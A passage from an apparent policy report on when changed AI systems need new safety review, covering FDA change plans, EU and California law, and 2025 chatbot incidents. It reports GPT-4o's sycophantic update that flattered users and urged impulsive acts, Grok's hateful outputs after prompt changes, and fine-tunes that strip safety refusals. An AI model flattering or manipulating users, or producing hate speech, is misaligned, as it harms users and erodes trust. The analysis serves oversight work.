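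The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company has to set the passing scores in advance and keep the test data away from the model's developers. It should compare each new version with the previous one and with the original.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the company assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect. The nuclear rule has no equivalent, because each 50.59 evaluation covers one project. A plan is also narrower than the NRC's proposed approval of a licensee's modelling programme, since the FDA approves particular changes as well as the process for making them.

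If a retrained model misses its passing score, the company must record the failure and keep the new version off the market. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. The company must also follow the plan closely. In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

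When a company makes a planned change, it documents the change, updates the device's labeling and summarizes what it has done in its next submission, if there is one. The FDA does not review the change when it is made, so, as with screenings under 50.59, the regulator may learn of it long afterward. If a company wants to show that a new product is equivalent to a device with a plan, it has to compare the product with the version from before the planned changes, which blocks one route to drift.

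### A lung-scan program's second version

IMVARIA's Fibresolve reads CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, along with a plan for future changes. The second version adds another image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program uses the first version.

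*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Requirement for version 2 |
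|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | above 30%, and less than 10 points worse than version 1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | above 80%, and less than 10 points worse than version 1 |

The update must meet the requirements even after allowing for chance. The estimated gain in sensitivity was 3.6 points, with an uncertainty range from a 1.2-point loss to a 9.1-point gain. Even a 1.2-point loss is well within the 10-point allowance, so the update passed. The range includes zero, so the results don't show that the second version is better.

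The 30% floor is much stricter than the 10-point allowance from a starting figure of 41% suggests. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its true sensitivity is above 30%, an update has to find at least 33 of the 83 patients, and the first version found only 34. Because the floor stays the same across updates, a series of slightly worse versions would soon fail.

The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, which weakens the evidence. If it had tested ten unrelated candidates, each with a true sensitivity of exactly 30%, each would have had about a 4% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passed would have been nearly one in three. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe a single planned change, so this probably didn't happen. But the risk of a lucky pass grows with every update that the company tests on these patients,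 whose records date from 2005 to 2018.

Averages also hide what happened to individual patients. The two versions disagreed about ten of the 300, and the published figures imply that the second version was right about eight of them and wrong about two whom the first had classified correctly. A doctor who had learned when to trust the first version would have no obvious way to tell which patients' results had changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats this as a problem even when the update is permitted. It argues that companies should set thresholds for which changes to disclose and to whom, because announcing every change would overwhelm users and announcing none would mislead them. The FDA recommends that labeling mention the plan and describe the changes made under it, which would at least prevent unannounced updates.

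### Few companies use the plans

In 2024 the FDA authorized 168 devices that use machine learning, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University also found that most manufacturers don't use a PCCP, and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

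One explanation is that a plan covers only what the company can foresee when it submits the device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on the EU's proposal to adopt such plans for medical devices, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict their changes that early. Some manufacturers may also not intend to retrain their models, and so have nothing to put in a plan. The low share therefore doesn't prove that the method fails, but it does mean there is little experience to judge it by. Neither these counts nor the Fibresolve study, which was a test on old records, measures how updated devices perform in hospitals.

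### Why one intended use matters

Under section 515C, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The company retrains it under a plan and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. The company can't offer prediction as a feature without a new submission, because the plan's description and tests didn't cover it.

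Further training often gives general-purpose models abilities that nobody planned. The model behind a pharmacy's chat assistant may also write software, translate contracts and discuss personal problems. If its developer defined the intended use as answering whatever people ask, the definition would set no useful limit because every new ability would fall within it. A list of every use would be out of date within weeks.

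Measuring the performance of the pharmacy's assistant is also harder. Each patient in the Fibresolve study either had the disease or didn't, and doctors had examined lung tissue from 94.7% of them to help diagnose them. The pharmacy could build a similar test for questions with one right answer, such as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. But the assistant's error rate on doses would be weak evidence of how it responds to a customer who sounds suicidal, and two careful reviewers might disagree about which of two replies to that customer was better.

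The FDA advises judging software by severity alone when nobody can estimate likelihood. If developers applied this advice to general-purpose models, almost every retraining would need review, because the worst thing such a model might do is very bad whatever the developer has just changed. A change test is supposed to prevent the delays this would cause.

Even for a medical device, a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Replacing a general-purpose model with its successor would be hard to fit into a plan. Language models can still be medical devices. According to the vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses one to communicate with patients, in December 2025. But a device needs a stated medical purpose, which gives the regulator something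 to compare later changes with.

### A plan for a safety filter

Some parts of a general-purpose system do have a single job. One example is a filter that blocks messages asking how to misuse medicines. Reviewers can label a set of real messages as ones to block or allow, and the developer can then count how many the filter wrongly blocks and how many it wrongly allows. In nuclear terms, this job is a design function, and the safety case for the whole product may depend on the filter.

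A plan for this filter could follow the FDA's structure. Suppose the approved filter catches 96% of 2,000 harmful test messages and wrongly blocks 2% of 10,000 harmless ones. The developer plans to retrain it every month on newly reported messages, without changing what it is meant to block. Each new version must catch at least 95% of the harmful messages and block no more than 2% of the harmless ones. If next month's version catches only 1,890 of the 2,000, or 94.5%, it fails, so the developer keeps the old filter in place and records the failure.

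With 2,000 harmful test messages, chance alone can move the measured rate by almost one percentage point in either direction. With 200, it can move the rate by nearly three points, so the developer couldn't tell whether the filter had gotten one point worse.

Retraining also involves luck, because training starts from random settings and takes the examples in a random order. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained models to detect made-up answers, using 36 recipes and running each one 59 times. With one recipe, about one run in five fell below the required score, and several runs did little better than guessing. A developer that tests each filter before release will probably catch a bad run. But it could also keep retraining until one version happened to pass, and the regulator would see only that version.

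Choi and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how many runs they made and how many failed. They surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models, and none of it included this information. A developer would need about 59 successful runs in a row to claim with 95% confidence that its recipe fails less than one time in twenty, because a recipe that fails one time in twenty still has about a 5% chance of succeeding all 59 times. A developer could afford that many runs for a small filter but not for a large general-purpose model.

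People try to get around the filter, which they don't do with a lung-scan program. The filter could go on catching 96% of the approved test messages for a year while missing a new phrasing that has become widely known. The protocol would have to add recent attacks to the test at every update and run the original filter on them too, to show whether a lower score came from harder messages or a worse filter.

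The plan would also have to name the model that the filter protects. If the developer replaced that model with a more capable one, the filter might still miss 4% of harmful messages, but each miss could do more damage. The FDA expects manufacturers to assess how a planned change affects a device's other functions. The developer of a filter would have to assess both how changes to the filter affect the model and how changes to the model affect the filter. It would also have to treat a new model as a change that the filter's plan does not cover.

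## EU and California law: when a changed general-purpose model counts as new

The FDA clears a medical device for a specific purpose and can compare each update with the cleared version. Lawmakers who regulate AI more generally need another way to decide when a changed product counts as new. Under the EU AI Act, the test for some AI systems depends on the effect of the change and the declared purpose. For general-purpose models, the European Commission relies mainly on the amount of further training. California's law uses a phrase that it does not define.

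### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The EU AI Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43(4) (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the current user keeps the modified system.

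Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system reaches the market that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has a copy of the definition in *Article 3*.

Suppose the provider of the applicant-ranking software stated in its assessment that it would retrain the model every quarter and keep its accuracy above a declared level. Retraining on schedule is then not a substantial modification. The provider needs a new assessment if it replaces the model with an unplanned one that falls below that level. It also needs one if it starts selling the software to help employers decide whom to dismiss, because this changes the software's purpose, even if the model is almost the same.

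If planned retraining lowers accuracy too far, the provider violates the accuracy requirement, but the retraining is still not a substantial modification because the provider had planned it.

The Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, are less precise. Under *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, a system counts as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a change of operating system. Read strictly, that wording is as broad as the old version of 50.59. The definition requires an actual effect on compliance, which is the better test. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels policy institute CERRE, says the Commission's AI Office is drafting guidelines on substantial modification.

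Article 43(4) also says that when a system continues to learn after it reaches the market, changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, do not count as substantial modifications. This rule resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the FDA reviews the plan before the company can use it. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the planned changes are narrow enough or that the tests are hard enough.

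Under another recital of the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes over the provider's role. It may then need information that only the original provider has. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the definition of substantial modification, but it set out what the original provider must hand over, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A provider that refuses can now be fined. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, which a developer can do by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

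None of this affects companies yet, because the same amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with an older product therefore has a reason to make large changes before the deadline and avoid them afterwards, even when a change would make the product safer.

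An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so these rules apply to it only if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. A separate part of the Act covers the general-purpose model the chatbot runs on.

### Modifying another company's model

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

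The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In principle, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

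The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. A fixed number would include small modifications of very large models and exclude thorough modifications of small ones. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

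The substitute can be much stricter than the normal criterion. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations, the normal limit is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^25. If the developer doesn't disclose its training compute and the modifier can't find it out, the limit is ten times lower, about 3.3 × 10^24.

A company whose modification crosses the threshold must document only that modification and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, so the company must also notify the European Commission and take on the additional safety duties. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

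### A fine-tune a thousandth the size

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, and another company fine-tunes it with 10^22. The threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 300 times the compute used for fine-tuning, so the company is not a provider by this criterion.

A fine-tune of 10^22 operations is large by everyday standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the model has 100 billion weights, 10^22 operations would train it on about 17 billion tokens. The pharmacy chain that fine-tunes its assistant on ten thousand old exchanges of 500 tokens each would use only 3 × 10^18 operations. It would need more than five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

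If the company instead used its 10^22 operations to train away the model's refusals to help make weapons, the result under the criterion would be the same because the compute is the same. Yet experiments show that far smaller fine-tunes can undo a model's safety training. Choi and colleagues found that even repeated runs of the same recipe can differ widely.

The principle behind the criterion could still apply, because removing the refusals might significantly change the model's systemic risk. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and call for a case-by-case assessment. But the FAQ presents the figure as the test, and a company deciding whether to hire a lawyer will probably rely on the FAQ.

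The Commission's reasoning for the line makes the original developer responsible for the effects of modifications below it. The Commission expects that a developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change the systemic risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is fair if the developer hosts the model and runs the fine-tune for its customer. The guidelines even suggest that such a fine-tune may count as the developer's own modification, because control over the weights is an important factor. But a developer that has published the weights may never learn that a fine-tune took place.

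The guidelines also leave open whether successive modifications add up. The company could repeat its fine-tune 300 times without any one run approaching the threshold. Two companies could each add 2 × 10^24 operations, one after the other, and together exceed a third of the original compute, although neither would do so alone. The nuclear industry's 10% allowance has the same weakness, because each change can use it afresh.

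Measurement error is a smaller problem because it matters only near the threshold, where few companies are. Companies may estimate their compute with an error of up to 30%, so an estimate of 3.0 × 10^24, below the threshold, is acceptable even if the true figure is 3.9 × 10^24, above it.

### The original developer's later training

When the original developer does the further training, the one-third criterion doesn't apply. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and to include everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes later development by the original provider as "never a new model".

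Under this approach, a product's name does not determine whether it is a new model. Two releases with different version numbers can be one model if the developer built both from the same pre-training run. A successor with a new pre-training run is a new model, even if it keeps the old name. The Commission takes this approach because developers merge weights, compress models and train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

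The developer must still keep its documentation up to date for the model's whole lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. If the model is below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must keep counting training compute, because later training can take the total over the threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks.

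But treating every update as the same model favors older models. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to "their entire lifecycle". A developer could therefore heavily retrain an old model in 2026 and keep the later deadline, while a competitor releasing a less capable new model would have to comply at once.

A continuous duty also gives a developer little guidance on whether a particular update needs a new assessment before release, but the Code of Practice is more specific.

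### When a signatory must update its report

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

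Under the safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report for each model with systemic risk. In it, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The report is the closest equivalent in AI law to a nuclear plant's safety analysis report.

The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been materially undermined. The chapter's examples include:

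- a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or in the products that contain it
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable

If the company deliberately causes the change, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. In the terms of 10 CFR 50.59, the company always does the evaluation, and no result leads to a license amendment.

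A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

A company judges similar safety separately for each systemic risk, by comparing the model with a reference model that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the chapter came out. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that don't significantly raise the risk. And the company must know of no difference in design, abilities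 or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk. A model that qualifies also needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk.

These conditions work much like the screening step in 50.59, with benchmarks added. The benchmarks are an improvement, because at San Onofre the company screened its new steam generators based on a prediction. But benchmarks of dangerous abilities are better at detecting that a model knows more chemistry than that it has become more willing to talk about it. Catching a change in willingness therefore depends on the third condition, which covers only differences the company knows about.

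### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies that signed the Code, it focuses on whether they follow it. Companies that didn't sign can expect more questions, including about modifications to their models.

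The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

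*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. That is close to asking whether the companies updated their reports when the Code required it, but the Commission has not announced a decision on whether a changed model needed a new assessment. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies themselves declare. The groups want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results itself.

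### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The model in the example above, at 10^25 operations, is therefore outside the law no matter how its behavior changes.

Above the threshold, a developer must publish a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines "frontier model" in detail but not "substantially modified". A developer could read the phrase as covering only heavy retraining, or as covering any update that changes a dangerous ability. Both readings are reasonable, and the developer can choose either unless the state's attorney general challenges the choice in court. New York's law, which lawmakers amended to follow California's more closely,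 sets a similar duty.

California's phrase resembles the EU's "substantial modification", but it applies to the largest models and requires developers to publish a document online, whereas the EU term applies to high-risk systems and requires a new conformity assessment.

### Size, effect or purpose

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system | an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | a new conformity assessment |
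| EU, another company's general-purpose model | a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute | a provider's duties, limited to the modification unless the model has systemic risk |
| EU, the developer's own general-purpose model | a new large pre-training run | a new model with its own documentation |
| Code of Practice | a material change in the grounds for accepting the risks | a new assessment and an updated report before release |
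| California | a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | a published report |

A size trigger is useful because a company can apply it before it starts work. Two engineers who count the operations will get roughly the same answer, and a small firm doesn't need a laboratory to learn whether the law covers it. The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and chose it largely because it is easy to check. But the count covers only training compute, so giving a model a new system prompt, a looser safety filter or access to customers' bank accounts can never set off the trigger.

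A trigger based on effect covers all of these because it applies to what the changed product does. But the company must test a change to find out whether the change needs a full assessment, and it will find only the effects it tests for. The trigger's coverage also depends on which effects count. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a system can stay within its legal requirements while its accuracy shifts for one group of patients. Caputo's proposed trigger for government agencies is narrower, since it counts only a change to the rule that the agency applies.

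Purpose is the only one of the three triggers that covers a change of use without any technical change. Like the FDA's intended use, it sets no useful limit for a general-purpose model, but it works better for a product built on one. The pharmacy's assistant is meant to answer customers' questions, and if the company began using it to screen job applicants, its purpose would clearly have changed. The purpose trigger should therefore apply to the company that deploys the model.

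It is more useful to consider both the compute used for a change and the change's effect than to consider either alone. Retraining with a third of the original compute almost certainly changes the model in ways that the developer's tests will partly miss, so it is reasonable to require a full assessment whatever the test results. But a small amount of compute is no evidence of a small effect, and a rule that exempts low-compute changes from testing will miss fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

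## Two unannounced changes in 2025: a ChatGPT update and Grok's system prompt

Two well-known chatbot failures of 2025 came from changes that counting training compute would not have caught. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted political material in May and antisemitic material in July, both times after its instructions changed. Users learned of each change from the chatbot's behavior.

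### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company changes a model without changing its name. By May 2025 it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, OpenAI trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Separate signals may measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

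The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on what a user has told it before. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback of this kind.

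The new version did more than pay compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the launch, OpenAI had put it through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test sets | math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | generally good |
| Trial use by in-house experts | how the model feels to talk to | some testers found it slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
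| Safety evaluations | mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but they were not yet part of its launch process. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a reference document that covered the problem, but no test of whether the new version complied with it.

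The user trial was also weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people. Edison had a similar problem at San Onofre, where it judged its new steam generators by its supplier's own faulty predictions.

OpenAI then launched the update, which had good metrics, despite the unease of a few testers. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

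The emergency edit would have had to wait if every change to a system prompt needed prior approval. Restoring the old version is an easier case, because under 10 CFR 50.59 returning equipment to its described condition is not a change.

OpenAI treated the update as a change that needed a safety check, but the checks that could block a launch covered other harms. Afterwards it promised to make problems with behavior, including deception, reliability and personality, a formal reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be small.

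The first promise is the most important because it changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. In April, OpenAI resolved its doubts about the update in favor of launching it. At the screening stage of the nuclear rule, a licensee that cannot rule out a harmful effect has to do a full evaluation. OpenAI's new policy is closer to that approach, though the company still decides for itself how much concern is enough to stop a launch.

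### Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, showed Grok a photo she had taken at a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. The problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

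xAI explained itself late the next day. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The employee had got around the company's code review. Something similar had happened in February, when Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder said then that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

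In May the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking changes to it. It also promised checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and a team to monitor the bot around the clock. It did not say how someone had been able to make the edit or why nobody had noticed it at first.

These controls did not prevent the July episode. According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), engineers updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update added retired instructions to Grok's input. Over the next 16 hours, the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI disabled it.

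To find the cause, xAI removed instructions in turn and watched how the answers changed, a method called ablation. It blamed three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these instructions, Grok matched the hate speech in threads full of it. A reviewer might approve each line on its own, and two of the three are ordinary advice for writing on social media.

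In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple". Her letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, says that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. A change test that covers only retraining would therefore have missed the incident, even though the product's public behavior changed more in one night than it would with most retraining.

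Lim's account leaves out an edit made before the code change. PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI rewrote Grok's published system prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk announced at the time that Grok had improved "significantly". The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the worst posts came after the code change and not right after the weekend. But both sets of instructions encouraged similar behavior, and xAI's statement does not establish that the retired lines would have had the same effect without the weekend edit.

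In May, the xAI employee skipped the existing review. In July, xAI said that it evaluates Grok extensively before any update and that the bug departed from this process. Engineers most likely saw the July change as routine code work that would not alter Grok's instructions, and so did not think it needed a safety check. Similarly, nobody at Millstone applied the nuclear rule because nobody recognized the change.

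Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), a bipartisan group of lawmakers, asked xAI in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* whether evaluations before the May and July updates had given any warning and, if so, why it had released the updates. They asked, too, which checks on prompt changes the company had actually put in place after May. The Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2025) also published the letter.

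xAI designed the May controls on the assumption that a dangerous change would be an edit to the prompt. If engineers had been required to state on a screening form whether they were editing the system prompt, the author of the July code could truthfully have answered no. It would be better to ask whether the work could alter any text that reaches the model. xAI could also use a program to compare the complete instructions Grok receives with the last approved set and stop the bot if they differ. This check would have caught the May edit and the July code, but not the weekend edit, which the company made on purpose.

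### Faults that nobody meant to introduce

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software silently made its Claude models' answers worse, although the company had not intended to change the models, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third appeared when engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it, and exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding.

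Anthropic had checks for changes like these, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and a first release to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked standard. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use, because tests on a correctly configured copy cannot show that requests are going to the wrong server.

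Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its programming tool to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the model's replies.

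The third change is the closest to Grok's, although its effects were far milder. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests while removing lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes that might reduce quality gradually. Anthropic would be screening prompt edits much as a licensee screens plant changes, but more for product quality than for safety.

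The bug in the second change passed human and automated code reviews and several rounds of automated tests. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the tool displays the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic now plans to have more of its employees use the exact public version.

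### Detecting a silent change from outside

A company that uses someone else's model can save the model's answers to a fixed set of questions and ask the same questions again later. Badagi and colleagues recommend running such tests continuously, not only before a release, because providers update and retire models on their own schedules. They consider a single good run weak evidence and a steady record over several weeks much stronger.

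How often the test runs matters because some episodes are short. A weekly test would have had about a one-in-ten chance of running during the 16 hours of Grok's July episode, and a better than even chance of running during the roughly four days when the GPT-4o update was fully in use.

One way to summarize the comparison is to count the requests that two versions treat differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define this share as

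D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

where x is a request and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for it. An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or approving a transaction.

Suppose the pharmacy from earlier sections keeps 500 questions. The old version of its assistant answers 400 of them, refers 60 to a pharmacist and refuses 40. The new version has the same totals, but it answers 20 questions that the old one referred and refers 20 that the old one answered. A report of the totals would show no change, but D is 40 out of 500, or 8%, and the pharmacy has 40 questions to read. The 20 that no longer reach a pharmacist deserve the most attention.

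A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so the pharmacy should also measure this variation by first running the questions twice on the same version. If 3% of outcomes differ between those runs, an 8% difference after an update reflects a real change, while a 4% difference could easily be chance.

An update can produce a high D by changing outcomes for the better, so a high D is not evidence of harm. Abbas and colleagues note that the measure also cannot detect a change in what an answer says when the type of outcome stays the same, so a low D is not evidence of safety. This limit is serious because it covers nearly everything that went wrong in the two 2025 incidents. GPT-4o answered its users both before and after the April update, but its answers became more flattering. Grok answered a question about baseball with a comment about South Africa, which still counts as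 an answer. D would have been close to zero in both cases.

Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring whether answers are correct. For sycophancy, a tester could write 200 messages in which the user states something false and count how often the model agrees. But the tester has to think of sycophancy before the update to write that test. Abbas and colleagues also recommend using a fixed set of questions together with a fresh one. The fixed set shows whether the model now treats the same requests differently, and the fresh set can reveal problems with requests nobody was making a year ago.

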